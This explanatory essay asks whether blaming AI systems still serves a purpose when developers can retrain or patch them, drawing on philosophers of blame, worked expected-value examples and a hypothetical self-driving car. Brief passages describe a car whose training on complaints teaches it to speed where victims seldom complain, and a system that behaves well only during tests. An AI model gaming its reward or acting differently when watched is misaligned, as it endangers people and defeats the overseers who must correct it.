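# Whether blaming an AI system makes sense when its developers can modify it directly

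## Forward-looking blame and the ways developers change a model

Blame is a negative response to someone's conduct, and philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies it. Some hold that the wrongdoer deserves it. Others justify it by its effects, chiefly that people who are blamed tend to behave better afterwards. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a problem for the second view, because the company that builds an AI system can usually change how it behaves without blaming it, by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or taking it out of service. Whether blaming the system would still serve a purpose depends on what blame does for people and on what a developer can change.

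### Blame, punishment and liability

In a case much like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a driver with a phone passes a car accident and does not call for help. A friend might tell him it was a disgrace, or might say nothing and think less of him. Both responses are blame. In *Accountability (II)*, Bennett (2008) counts resentment, fault-finding, abuse and the demand for punishment among the forms of blame, and distinguishes them all from blaming a faulty compass for an accident. Blaming the compass only identifies a cause, while blame in the stronger sense treats its object as a person and carries censure. People easily confuse the two when the object is a computer program. An engineer who blames the model for an outage may mean only that the model caused it. Here, "reproach" means blame expressed directly to the wrongdoer, including a scolding chat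 message to an AI system.

In punishment, unlike in blame, an authority imposes some loss on the offender. Either can happen without the other, as when a court fines a motorist whom nobody resents, or a daughter blames her father but never punishes him.

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, often by paying for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the conditions that most accounts set for moral responsibility: the person's action helped to cause the outcome, the person could foresee it, and the person was free to act differently. Liability overlaps with moral responsibility but can follow other rules. The entry describes an Italian case in which a judge convicted three Google executives after students uploaded a video of an assault on a disabled person to YouTube. Critics protested that no platform can check every upload.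 Defenders of the ruling answered that Google should not escape liability for damage that its profitable business had caused, and that argument does not need any executive to have done something shameful. (An appeals court later acquitted the three.)

### Desert and good effects

The judgement that a wrongdoer deserves blame is about a past act. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, uses the philosopher Derk Pereboom's standard definition of "basic desert", under which an agent deserves blame just because she did the act and understood its moral status, whatever good or harm the blaming does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* traces a related view to Kant, that blaming a person recognises her as a rational being who freely chose her act.

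Forward-looking blame is justified by its good effects, such as better conduct later. It has a large advantage over blame based on basic desert, which seems to require a kind of free will that may not exist. Philosophers widely accept, as Gogoshin reports, that forward-looking accounts avoid this problem. This also makes it easier to justify blaming an AI system, because nobody has to show that the system has free will or deserves to suffer for its errors, only that blaming it would do some good.

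### Blame as an incentive

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, gave the simple version of the forward-looking view in *Fragen der Ethik* (1930), translated as *Problems of Ethics*. According to Bonicalzi's *Free Will* (2024), he thought that a civilised society could not justify punishment by the wish for revenge. He called punishment "an educative measure" (quoted in Campbell's *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, 1951). It forms motives, partly to stop the offender from repeating the act and partly to stop other people from copying it.

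Schlick concluded that asking who is responsible for an act means asking whom to punish or reward if the punishment or reward is to work. The first cause of the act does not matter. A great-grandparent may have passed on vicious tendencies, but nobody can measure that contribution, and the great-grandparent is usually beyond the reach of punishment or reward. Schlick never gave a formal definition, so Campbell wrote one for him, under which a man is morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment can favourably affect the motives that led to it.

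On Bennett's account, "moral pressure" ranges from a faint sign of disapproval to a dire penalty, and all of it works by giving a person a thought of the form "if I do this, that is likely to follow", which may change a later decision. Pressure is useless where no such thought would have stopped the person, and this is supposed to explain why people excuse babies and the insane. The account also explains a case that Bonicalzi takes from Schlick, in which someone acts under a threat. Blame goes to whoever made the threat, because that person's behaviour is what society needs to change.

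J. J. C. Smart took a similar line in *Free Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). In his abstract on PhilArchive, he sets out to refute the "libertarian" theory of free will, which holds that free choices are not fully causally determined, and to work out how its failure should change common attitudes of praise and blame. His example is a schoolboy who has not done his homework. If the boy is too slow to do it, threatening him is silly because a threat won't make him cleverer. If he is lazy, a threat may well get the homework done, and the schoolmaster is right to hold him responsible.

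On this view, each act of blame seems justified only if it does some good itself. Daniel Dennett's version, which Gogoshin describes, relaxes this requirement. He defends the general practice of holding people responsible, within limits that nobody examines too closely, because it produces more responsible behaviour overall with tolerable drawbacks. A particular reproach may then achieve nothing and still belong to a practice worth keeping.

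Critics have doubted that any of this describes blame. Campbell points out that people hold the long dead responsible, though no one can improve their motives now. He also imagines a sincere but muddle-headed citizen whose conscience leads him, at great personal sacrifice, to endanger everyone else. Society may press him to stop without thinking him wicked. Bonicalzi finds Campbell's argument unpersuasive, because Schlick cares whether one could in theory identify the agent in whom the causes of the act came together, not whether anyone can still punish that agent.

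Bennett raises the deeper objection that blame involves something like hostility, whereas a person who applies moral pressure purely for its results can be perfectly cheerful. He adds that people cannot closely control their resentment by asking what will turn out best. This seems right as a description of blame, and Schlick's theory leaves the hostility out. But the objection does less damage to the claim about what justifies blame. A defender of Schlick can agree that blame is hostile and still ask whether the hostility is worth having when it improves nobody.

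### Blame as moral education

Later writers tried to keep the forward-looking justification without reducing blame to reward and punishment. Gogoshin places Manuel Vargas (2013) and Victoria McGeer (2019) in this group. In their accounts, blame is meant to develop a person's sensitivity to moral reasons, such as the ability to notice that an act would hurt someone and to hold back for that reason. McGeer calls this sensitivity "an essentially social skill", which people build and maintain through feedback from others. When a friend shows resentment at a broken promise, the offender feels the force of that resentment and, over many such exchanges, internalizes the reason behind it.

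A driver who keeps to the speed limit illustrates the difference. If he does so only because he fears a fine, incentives have worked, but Vargas and McGeer want him to slow down because he might kill somebody. Gogoshin uses the same sort of driver to argue against them. Blame and praise give people selfish reasons to comply, so they may learn to avoid blame without ever learning why the conduct was wrong. For blame to teach them why, she argues, it has to come from someone with sound moral views and the standing to complain, be given in the right amount, and fall on a person disposed to take it well. Actual blame often meets none of these conditions.

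A forward-looking justification for blame therefore depends on blame's effects, and the evidence about these is mixed. Gogoshin cites Hanna Pickard, who argues that blame makes it harder for people who misuse drugs to change their behaviour. She also retells a history of Toyota by the philosopher Bruce Waller. In the company's early factories, managers blamed and fired individual workers for mistakes, so workers hid them and defective cars left the line. Toyota later welcomed reports of faults and looked for causes in the production system, and quality rose sharply. This case is limited evidence because Toyota changed a good deal at once and there was no comparison group, but it does suggest that even among human beings, fixing the system sometimes works better than blaming the person.

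On other accounts, blame also serves purposes such as protest or repairing relationships, but correction is the purpose for which a developer's tools might most obviously replace blame.

### How a developer changes a model

Current chatbots and coding agents run on language models. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it responds to a given text. A working product adds written instructions and ordinary software. Direct modification means changing the system's behaviour by altering any of these parts or replacing the whole system.

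Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using examples. The developer collects prompts and the responses the model should give. A training program computes how improbable the model makes each of those responses (the "loss", L) and adjusts every trainable weight slightly to lower the loss. If θ stands for the weights and η for the step size, each update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The program repeats this update many times.

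Reinforcement learning also alters the weights, but the developer doesn't need to write out the right answer. The model produces responses, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model that imitates human ratings, or an automatic test such as whether a piece of code runs. If the scorer overrates flattery, training makes the model more flattering. Engineers call the score a "reward", but it is a number used to calculate changes to the weights, and it has this effect whether or not the model expects anything. In Schlick's theory, by contrast, a penalty deters an offender because he expects it.

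A system prompt is text that the company running a product places before every conversation, such as an instruction never to delete files without asking. The company can rewrite it in minutes. The model may still fail to follow it, so developers also put software limits around the model: filters that block certain outputs, permissions that restrict which files or commands an agent can use, and a rule that a person must approve each payment. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it through that channel, whatever behavior its weights produce.

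The remaining methods swap one version for another. In a rollback, the developer restores an earlier version of the weights, prompt or software and loses any improvements the newer one had. In a replacement, the developer retires the model and uses another, which may have its own faults.

| Change | What it alters | How long it lasts | How many copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Until further training undoes it or another version takes over | Every copy that loads the new weights |
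| Reinforcement learning | Weights | The same | The same |
| New system prompt | Instructions only | As long as the company keeps the prompt | Every new conversation in that product, but not other products built on the same model |
| Software limits | Filters, permissions and approval steps | As long as they stay switched on | Every copy that runs behind that software |
| Rollback | The version in service | Until the developer releases another | Every copy the developer runs |
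| Replacement | The whole model | Until the next replacement | Every copy the developer runs |
| A message in one conversation | The text the model reads there | Until the conversation ends or the message drops out of view | One |

Retraining a model differs from punishing a person most sharply in how far the effect reaches. A company runs the same weights on many machines at once, so one round of training can change how a model behaves in millions of conversations. Punishing a thief reforms at most that thief, and other people learn from it only if they hear about it. If the company has published the weights, however, copies on other people's computers stay the same until their owners update them. Training is also imprecise. Removing one fault can introduce another, so developers have to test for new faults.

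Much depends on access, meaning a person's practical and legal ability to modify a particular system. The developer has full access. A business that rents the model can usually write the system prompt and set permissions. An ordinary user can do little more than type in the chat box.

A user's reproach affects a model's output within a conversation, because the model generates each word from its weights and the text it is given, and the reproach becomes part of that text. A coding agent told that it has just broken the build may well work more carefully for the rest of the session. But the reproach doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't carry over to new conversations or to those other users are having at the same time. There are two partial exceptions. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the same user's later ones, which extends the effect to that user's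 account but still leaves the weights unchanged. Some developers also collect conversations and train on them, so a reproach can end up influencing the weights, but only because the developer selected it as training material and thereby modified the model directly.

If blame is justified by the better conduct it leads to, and a developer can improve the conduct of every copy of a system by changing its weights or software, it is unclear what reason remains to blame the system. For Schlick and Smart, the answer depends on whether blame or direct modification changes behaviour more effectively. Vargas and McGeer would also have to ask whether retraining can produce the sensitivity to moral reasons that, on their view, people acquire through blame.

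## A broken car and the argument for repair over blame

The idea that repair should replace blame is older than language models. Basil Fawlty, the hotelier John Cleese played on British television, warned his stalled car, counted to three, gave it one more chance and then thrashed it with a branch. In *Let's all stop beating Basil's car*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2006) thinks viewers are right to laugh, because a sensible owner would check the carburettor, the spark plugs and the fuel. Likewise, instead of punishing a computer that malfunctions, people find the fault and fix it, usually by replacing a damaged part of the hardware or software.

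Human brains obey the laws of physics as surely as computers do, so Dawkins asks why we should treat a murderer differently from a faulty computer. He would have people regard murderers and vandals as "faulty units that need fixing or replacing". They would laugh at a judge passing sentence as they laugh at Basil Fawlty for beating his broken-down car, or at King Xerxes, who sentenced the sea to 300 lashes for wrecking his bridge of ships. He suggests that blame is a habit left by evolution, because treating others as agents with intentions is a useful fiction, quicker than working out the true causes of what they do.

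Dawkins doubted that he would ever manage to think this way himself, and he may not hold the view firmly. He later said he had no very well thought-out view of free will, though he accepted that causes determine behaviour, according to *Dawkins and Krauss on free will* (2017), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True.

Dawkins's main target is retribution, and his car analogy works well against making criminals suffer as payback. It works less well against forward-looking blame. Schlick also believed that behaviour has causes, and he recommended punishment because it can be one of those causes. Dawkins suggests that a murderer may have a defective component or a bad upbringing, education or genes, but he names no tool for repairing any of these in an adult.

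### Why warnings suit people and not cars

Dennett (2014) gives a general answer to this line of thought in *Reflections on "Free Will"*, though he was replying to the writer Sam Harris and mentions Dawkins only in passing. He holds that punishment and reward are for those who can respond rationally to reasons, including warnings, threats and promises. People differ in this ability, observers can detect the differences, and the ability can exist in a world where everything has a cause. A driver who hears that he will lose his licence may well slow down, but the warning, countdown and second chance that Fawlty gave his car could not have made any difference to it.

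Dennett illustrates the ability with a game of bridge. A player thoughtlessly wins a trick with his ace when he should have played a six, and his partner complains. The player could have chosen the six if the thought had occurred to him, and the complaint is one way to make it occur to him next time. Complaining to a mechanical doll built to play its highest card would achieve nothing, because it would play the ace whatever the circumstances.

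People also differ from cars in how hard they are to control. Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, a review of Dennett's debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, reports Dennett's view that controlling human beings is very difficult outside philosophers' thought experiments, and that if it were routine nobody would have free will. If so, blame looks like a method people use on each other because they lack a more direct one. Smart's schoolmaster, for example, threatens the lazy boy because he has no way to reduce the boy's laziness directly.

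Taken together, Dawkins and Dennett suggest that blame is for agents whom nobody can repair, though neither says this and the car example cannot establish it. A car can be repaired and does not respond to warnings, so either fact might explain why thrashing it is silly. The second seems to be enough, since blaming a car makes no more sense when it breaks down a hundred miles from the nearest garage. Most adults differ from the car in both respects. A language model's developer can retrain it, but a reproach typed into a conversation can also change what the model does there. Comparing the model to a car or an adult does not settle what to do when both methods have some effect.

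In a passage Dennett quotes, Harris would demand change from people who can change and "chart some other course" where demands are useless. With an AI system, a developer has grounds to reverse that order by repairing the system first and making demands only if the repair fails.

Dennett himself would have seen little value in making demands of an AI system. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he calls the AI of the time tools rather than agents, because nobody could influence it by giving it reasons. His main example was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Today's chatbots often revise an answer when a user objects. Whether this counts as responding to reasons in Dennett's sense is open to dispute, but Schlick's kind of justification requires only that their conduct improve.

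### Gogoshin's case for further training

Gogoshin comes closer than Dawkins or Dennett to recommending repair for AI systems in particular. She grants that such systems are hard to predict, but she thinks developers can know the rate and range of their errors to some degree. Developers can then restrict a system's uses accordingly, or give it more data and training before release until it poses a morally acceptable level of risk. She sees a clear danger when people deploy a system too early or take its output for granted in high-stakes decisions. She later adds that AI systems, unlike humans, "can be readily reformed", and offers this as one reason why people might come to accept an AI system's errors even when holding it responsible gives them no satisfaction.

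Gogoshin's case against blame does not depend on this, because she doubts the worth of blaming anybody. Her proposal leaves out forward-looking blame as well as desert. She considers the objection that blame is worth keeping when it has good effects, and replies that those effects, such as compliance with rules, are either the wrong aim or available without blame. She also says that blaming AI systems will be ineffectual because nobody can legitimately hold them responsible. That does not follow, since an illegitimate reproach might still make a chatbot more careful for the next hour. Gogoshin would object to blaming even an AI system that nobody could modify, so she can't be counted among those who think blame is pointless because developers can modify the system.

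Her proposal is modeled on Waller's "no-blame systems approach", which Toyota adopted and which, by Waller's account, also dramatically reduced errors in air traffic control. Dennett had already questioned how widely such examples apply in his 2012 review of Waller's earlier book, *Against Moral Responsibility*. He argues that a no-blame system works only against a background threat of punishment. Air traffic controllers, he says, know that they will lose their jobs and perhaps their freedom if they fail badly enough. He also asks what a no-blame hospital would do about a doctor who hides the evidence of his incompetence and refuses to cooperate with a hearing.

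This objection is strong when applied to people. It is weaker against repairing an AI system, because a developer can retrain the system without its cooperation or consent, although a system that behaved well only during tests would be harder to correct. Dennett's point still applies to the companies, which may need the threat of blame or punishment to make them test and repair their products. Declining to blame the system does not excuse whoever released it too soon.

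### The modifiability argument

These authors supply most of the parts of an argument that none of them states in full. Dawkins prefers repair to punishment, Schlick judges blame by its results, and Gogoshin believes that AI systems are easy to reform. The modifiability argument is a reconstruction from those parts:

1. Blaming an AI system is justified only by the good it does, and the only good it can do is to correct the system (correction).
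2. The developer can modify the system directly (access).
3. Direct modification is so reliable that, once the developer has used it, whatever remains for blame to correct is not worth the cost of blaming (reliability).
4. Direct modification is cheap enough for the developer to use on any fault worth correcting (cost).
5. Nobody should add a method of correction that costs more than the extra good it does.
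6. Therefore the developer should modify the system and should not blame it.

Anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve blame will reject the first premise. The argument is for people who accept a forward-looking justification for blame and want to know whether it covers AI. Its conclusion applies only to people who have access to modify the system.

Modification can usually be better than blame without making blame pointless. It is better on average if its expected value is higher, where a method's expected value is the value of a fix times the chance of getting one, minus the cost. Dominance is a much stricter standard. One option dominates another when it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some, as a train ticket valid all day dominates one that costs the same but is valid only after ten. A developer with a dominant alternative to blame would never have reason to choose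 blame.

Blame is redundant if it adds nothing of net value once the developer has modified the system, whether or not blame alone would have been better than modification alone. Similarly, an umbrella is redundant for someone already wearing a good raincoat if it keeps off too little extra rain to be worth carrying, even though on some days the umbrella alone would have been the better choice.

### An invented example

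Suppose a hair salon uses an AI booking assistant that keeps double-booking customers. The assistant saves notes on what people tell it, so a reproach could have a lasting effect. Reproaching it costs 10 units, mostly in staff time, and has a 0.2 chance of fixing the fault. Modifying it costs 100 units and has a 0.8 chance. Whether one method works doesn't affect the other's chance of working.

If a cure is worth V, blame alone has an expected value of 0.2V − 10, and modification alone has an expected value of 0.8V − 100. Using both fails only if each fails, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so using both has an expected value of 0.84V − 110.

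| Worth of a cure (V) | Blame alone | Modification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −20 | −26 |
| 200 | 30 | 60 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 700 | 730 |

When a cure is worth only 100 units, the developer does best to only reproach the assistant, because modifying it takes as many units as the cure is worth. At 200, modification alone is best, and adding a reproach loses 2 units. At 1,000, the developer should do both. The best choice changes at 150 and at 250, so the advice to modify and not blame is right only between those values. Above 250, a reproach is worth adding because in 4 cases out of 100 it succeeds where modification has failed, and that chance is then worth more than the 10 units a reproach takes.

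Modification does not dominate blame anywhere in this table, even at 1,000, where its expected value is more than three times as high. If neither method would have worked, the developer loses 100 by modifying the assistant and only 10 by reproaching it. If both would have worked, reproach gives the same cure for 90 less. If only reproach would have worked, the developer who chose modification has lost 100 and still has the fault. Modification comes out ahead only when it would have worked and reproach would not, but that happens 64 per cent of the time, which makes modification far better on average.

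Modification would dominate blame here only if it cost no more than a reproach and worked whenever a reproach would, which few developers could promise. The third premise claims that blame is redundant, which is easier to defend. When a cure is worth 200, blame is redundant but not dominated, because adding a reproach to a modification brings less benefit than it costs. If modification works with chance m, blame works with chance b, and a cure is worth V, adding blame is worthwhile only when (1 − m) × b × V is greater than the cost of blaming. If m rose from 0.8 to 0.99, a cure would have to be worth more than 5,000 before a reproach was worth adding.

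These results assume that whether a fault survives retraining is independent of whether it survives a reproach. If the same faults survive both, blame adds nothing at any value of V. If a reproach cured exactly the faults that retraining missed, the two together would always work, and at V = 200 they would be worth 90, compared with 60 for modification alone. A real developer would have to test which of these cases is closer to the truth.

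The table also includes only one attempt at modification. A second attempt with the same odds would use another 100 units and raise the chance of a cure to 0.96. If a cure is worth 1,000, the expected value is then 760, compared with 730 for one modification and a reproach. Adding a reproach after the second attempt would gain 8 units and use 10. But a fault that has survived one round of retraining may well be harder to fix, which would give the second round worse odds than the first.

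### One patch and a million copies

Now suppose a million salons run identical copies of the assistant, and a cure is worth 100 to each. With a single copy, blame did best when a cure was worth 100. A reproach goes into only one copy's notes, so someone has to reproach each copy separately, for an expected gain of 10 per copy, or 10 million in all. The developer writes one patch for 100 units and sends it to every salon. Its expected value is 80 million less 100, or 79,999,900. Reproaching every copy as well would reduce this to 73,999,900.

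The ranking reverses with only two copies, at 60 for the patch against 20 for two reproaches. With a million copies, the patch costs one ten-thousandth of a unit per copy, so the cost premise almost certainly holds.

Having many copies supports the reliability premise less directly. If a cure is worth 1,000 units at each salon and the developer makes only one patch, reproaching every copy still adds 30 units per copy. But a second patch now costs almost nothing per copy, and if it is as likely to work as the first, reproaches are no longer worthwhile. A developer with a million copies can justify repeated attempts at repair, while a developer with one copy often can't. However, a patch that introduces a new fault introduces it in all million copies, while a clumsy reproach does damage in only one place.

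Copying also weakens the kind of blame that works through punishment. Dennett once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, and the difficulty was finding a penalty for breaking it. Locking the robot up would hardly inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept its software. He compares this with people who could back themselves up every week, who could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be back on Sunday with Friday night's memories. He concludes that robots are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Schlick's kind of punishment works because the offender expects to lose something, and a system with backups may have little to lose. The argument applies less to ordinary criticism. Telling an assistant that it booked two people for three o'clock may improve its next booking whether or not it has anything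 to fear.

### Where the premises could fail

The argument's easiest premise to check is that the person considering blame can modify the system, and most people can't. A stranger who has to deal with somebody else's AI agent cannot retrain it, so modification is not an alternative to blame for her. She may only be able to reproach the agent or complain to its owner. The argument could still give the owner a reason not to bother with blame, and she could reasonably ask why the owner hasn't fixed the agent.

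Whether the reliability premise holds depends on test results for the particular fault. A patch may work in the laboratory and fail in use. A fair comparison also requires measuring how well blame works, but the figure of 0.2 for the booking assistant was made up.

A repair takes engineers' time, the developer has to test the new version, and customers may lose the service or suffer further errors while they wait. Spreading the engineering cost over a million copies makes it small for each customer, but the repair does not arrive any sooner.

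The correction premise is the most open to philosophical dispute, and Gogoshin's survey of theories of blame includes several rivals to it. Miranda Fricker thinks the point of blame is remorse, in which the wrongdoer painfully comes to see what was wrong with the act. T. M. Scanlon argues that blame changes a relationship the wrong has damaged, as when someone stops confiding in a partner who has betrayed a secret. Paulina Sliwa thinks it also informs people of the duties a wrong creates, such as the duty to apologise. Angela Smith treats blame as a protest against the moral claim implicit in what the wrongdoer did.

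Retraining is not designed to do any of these things. If a chatbot insults a customer, a patch may prevent the next insult without anyone telling the customer that this one was wrong. The company can say so by apologising, without anyone needing to blame the chatbot. Remorse seems to require a wrongdoer who can feel it, and it is doubtful that any current AI system can. Protest is the hardest of the four to dismiss because, on Smith's account, a protester may want acknowledgement from the wider moral community, which other people can give even if the AI system cannot.

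## A self-driving car that puts speed before pedestrians

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, reject the modifiability argument's assumption that correction is the only good that blaming an AI system can do. Their recurring example is a self-driving car that ranks getting its customers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. Unlike Basil Fawlty's car, it has not broken down; it drives badly because its priorities are bad. They think that blaming such a car could do several kinds of good, most of which do not depend on changing how it drives.

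They list what blame does for people and ask which of these effects would remain if the target were an AI system. They describe blame broadly, as a reaction to something bad about someone or about what they did, so open anger, private resentment and calmly unfriending someone online all count. They call any good effect of blame a "function". If blaming a new kind of thing would still have enough of these effects, people have a pro tanto reason to blame it, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. People would not be obliged to blame a car, and sometimes they should blame only the designer or the company.

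Following the philosopher Christian List, Altehenger and Menges consider only systems that have something like beliefs about their surroundings and something like goals, and that act on both. They assume that many existing systems meet this standard, without assuming that any of them is conscious. Toddlers and wild animals also meet the standard, so meeting it does not show that a system is blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges treat whether blaming the system makes sense as a separate question. List suggested backing AI systems with insurance or other assets so that victims could receive compensation, but he did not discuss blame.

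One can test the modifiability argument by asking whether a silent patch would serve each of the six functions of blame that Altehenger and Menges describe, though they do not make this comparison themselves. Suppose the car nearly hits a woman on a crossing. The developer finds that the car ranks speed above pedestrians, corrects the ranking in every car overnight and tells nobody.

They give up the first, retribution, because they see nothing good in a guilty party's suffering for its own sake and doubt that blame could harm a car anyway. They suggest that harm requires a painful experience, a frustrated desire, a setback to some interest or a worse quality of life. Present systems plausibly have no experiences, and even if a car has desires in some minimal sense, nothing suggests that it wants to avoid criticism. The silent patch doesn't make the car suffer either. None of this weakens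 the forward-looking case for blame, and it may even strengthen it. Blaming people who are not blameworthy is usually wrong because it hurts them unfairly, and that objection seems not to apply if blame cannot hurt the car.

### Blame as information for the developer

Schlick cared most about blame's function of modifying behaviour, and a developer's patch seems to be a direct alternative to blame for that purpose. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways an AI system might change in response to blame. In one, the system registers several blaming responses and alerts a human supervisor, who assesses them and changes the system's priorities if she thinks they are justified. In the other, the system trains on many examples of blame and then uses new instances to update itself. They credit Gogoshin and the philosopher Daniel Tigard with suggesting earlier that reinforcement learning could produce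 such a system. They expect technical difficulties with both methods but see no obstacle in principle. Developers already train chatbots on users' ratings, a milder kind of feedback.

With either method, blame helps direct modification rather than competing with it. The supervisor learns from the blame that the car's priorities need changing, and she changes them. A car that learns from blame also changes through an update to its weights or stored data, with the blame as input. Reproaching the salon's booking assistant was a separate attempt to fix it, whereas blaming the car fixes nothing by itself but makes it more likely that somebody will carry out the right modification.

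Suppose the developer has a 0.5 chance of noticing the fault unaided and a 0.6 chance if people complain. On the booking assistant's figures, a cure is worth 1,000 units and modifying a known fault is worth 700. The complaints are therefore worth 0.1 × 700, or 70 units, minus their cost. In general, if complaints raise the chance of noticing a fault from q to r, they are worth (r − q)(mV − C), where m is the chance that a modification works, V is the value of a cure and C is the cost of the modification.

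If m rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the value of the complaints rises from 70 to 89. Better modification made a reproach less useful in the case of the booking assistant, but it makes each fault more worth knowing about for a developer who depends on complaints to find faults. Blame used as information therefore becomes more valuable as systems become easier to modify, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the modifiability argument.

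Blame is a worse guide when the car learns from it without a supervisor. Suppose the training program gives the car 1 point for each minute it saves and takes away 20 for each complaint. Speeding past a pedestrian to save a minute then raises the expected score wherever fewer than 5 per cent of pedestrians would complain. On a street where 2 per cent complain, speeding gains 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 points on average, so training makes the car more likely to speed. Where 30 per cent complain, speeding loses 5 points on average, so training makes the car careful. The car resembles Gogoshin's driver, who complies only to avoid blame.

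Passengers probably have an app for complaining about a slow journey, but the woman on the crossing has none. A car that learned from blame might therefore learn to put speed before pedestrians, the same ranking that put her in danger. A human supervisor could at least notice that pedestrians' complaints were missing.

Altehenger and Menges suggest that a machine might respond to blame better than people do. People who accept a criticism may lack the willpower to act on it, or they may turn on the critic, but a well-programmed system doesn't have to do either. The point about willpower seems too hopeful. A car that has learned to slow down at marked crossings may still pass a child at the roadside without slowing, because its training didn't cover that case.

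### Whether a neutral bug report would do as well

A pedestrian could instead send the company a neutral report of when and where one of its cars failed to slow for an occupied crossing. An engineer would learn more from this than from an insult. If such reports make the company as likely to notice the fault as blame does, and take no more effort, blame adds nothing.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, give some reason to think that a neutral report would leave something out. They deny that AI systems can be responsible for anything, but they want companies and regulators to use public blame of AI to diagnose problems. Some people blame a system because they do not understand how it works, which suggests that its makers have explained it badly. Others complain that it overruled them or that they could not intervene, which suggests that it has taken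 too much control away from people. When people condemn a system, for example for putting lives at risk, this indicates that it has crossed a moral boundary. Killoran and Park think the response must then address the norms for using the system as well as its code.

An engineer who reads that the car passed within a metre of a pedestrian at 40 kilometres an hour does not learn from that report whether people would accept the risk for a quicker journey. If people condemn the car, she learns that they would not. But she could learn the same thing from a calm letter stating that nobody should have to jump aside to save a passenger a minute. Unlike the report, the letter makes a moral judgement about what happened, yet its writer need not feel or express any anger at the car.

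Anger mainly adds evidence that the writer of a complaint means it. Altehenger and Menges point out that blaming responses are often nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. Anger also prompts complaints from people who would never have filled in a form. The fair comparison is between angry complaints and the reports that people would actually send, and a company that gives pedestrians no way to report a fault may hear only from the angry ones. How useful these complaints are depends on the company's other sources of information, such as the car's sensor records. Killoran and Park do not test whether companies that study blame repair their products any better.

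Blaming the car itself may also mislead its developer. According to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people may blame an AI system less when its actions do more harm. One proposed explanation is that serious harm makes them look for a human whose behaviour they can hope to change. Another is that a guilty human can serve as an example to other humans, while unplugging a guilty robot in public would not warn other robots. A developer who ranked faults by how much people blamed the car might therefore repair a fault that frightens pedestrians before one that injures them.

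She could reduce this error by also counting the blame people direct at her company. She learns as much about the crossing from a letter cursing the company for the way its car drives as from a letter cursing the car. Developers therefore have a good reason to listen to blame, because it is informative, but this is only a weak reason for anyone to aim it at the machine.

### What a silent patch leaves undone

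If a friend tells a mean joke about someone, blaming him starts a conversation in which he can explain himself, learn how the joke sounded and ask for forgiveness. In a paper accepted in April 2023, Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could yet have such a conversation with an AI system, since the systems they knew could not explain or justify how they reached their decisions. Current chatbots will explain and apologize when asked, though the explanation may not describe what produced the response.

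But people can also discuss a wrong without the wrongdoer. They still discuss what American slaveholders did, although no slaveholder can explain himself or reform, because these conversations help the living understand moral reasons and act on them. Altehenger and Menges think that blaming the self-driving car could start a similar conversation among the people who share the road with it.

A car that accepted no risk to pedestrians could hardly drive at all, so someone has to decide how much risk a quicker journey is worth. A developer who silently patches the car makes that decision alone, and the public never learns that there was a decision to make. Even if the patch greatly improves the car's driving, pedestrians get no say in how much danger they have to accept.

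Protest can make sense even when its target cannot listen. Besides Angela Smith's account, Altehenger and Menges rely on Matt Talbert, for whom protest is largely for the benefit of the protester and others who have suffered the same wrong. One can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it. The woman on the crossing can insist, to herself and to anyone nearby, that her safety matters more than saving a passenger a minute. She still has reason to do so after the developer silently patches the software, because the patch does not express her protest and she can still object to what the old version did, just as people object to what slaveholders did.

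Their fifth function is signalling, which they take from David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. Someone who angrily objects to a colleague's racist joke shows the victim that he is on her side and shows everyone else which norms they can expect him to follow. He can send these signals even when the joke-teller is absent. A bystander who calls the car's driving disgraceful similarly shows support for the woman and gives his neighbours some idea of how he himself drives. Altehenger and Menges expect people to need such signals more often as machines take over human jobs. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first, and suppose that many diners would want to show that they objected. If someone silently patched the robot instead, the other diners would not know who had objected.

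The signal works only if listeners take it as the speaker intends. In the research for *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), some participants rejected the idea of blaming software at all, with comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software". A bystander who shouts at the car may look ridiculous to people like these. They are more likely to understand his message if he complains about the company.

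An announced patch would do better than a silent one on all three counts. The company could publish the old and new rankings, apologise to the woman and ask pedestrians what they thought. But the improvement would come from the apology and the explanation, which the company could offer before the patch was ready.

### Condemning the company or the outcome

The woman and the bystander could perhaps condemn the company that put the car on the road, or condemn what happened, without blaming the car. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that an AI system is a tool built by people with clear interests, often corporate ones, and that treating it as a moral agent helps them dodge responsibility. But blaming the system doesn't have to mean excusing people. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, participants who accepted the idea of blaming machines blamed the AI system, its designer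 and its user to a similar degree.

Altehenger and Menges say the worry about shielding the maker is valid and that other considerations may outweigh their reason to blame the car. They add that sometimes no other party will be blameworthy. This might happen if the car picked up its ranking from training data in a way that no careful engineer could have foreseen. They also think the real culprit may be out of reach when the victim needs support, so that responding angrily to the car on the spot is the only way to show solidarity.

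Such emergencies must be very rare. A bystander can help the woman up and tell her that what happened was outrageous without first deciding whom he is angry with. The case in which the maker is blameless is harder to dismiss. Condemning the company for the ranking would be unfair, and condemning only the outcome would treat the near miss like the fall of a branch, even though the car detected the pedestrian and gave her safety less weight than a passenger's time.

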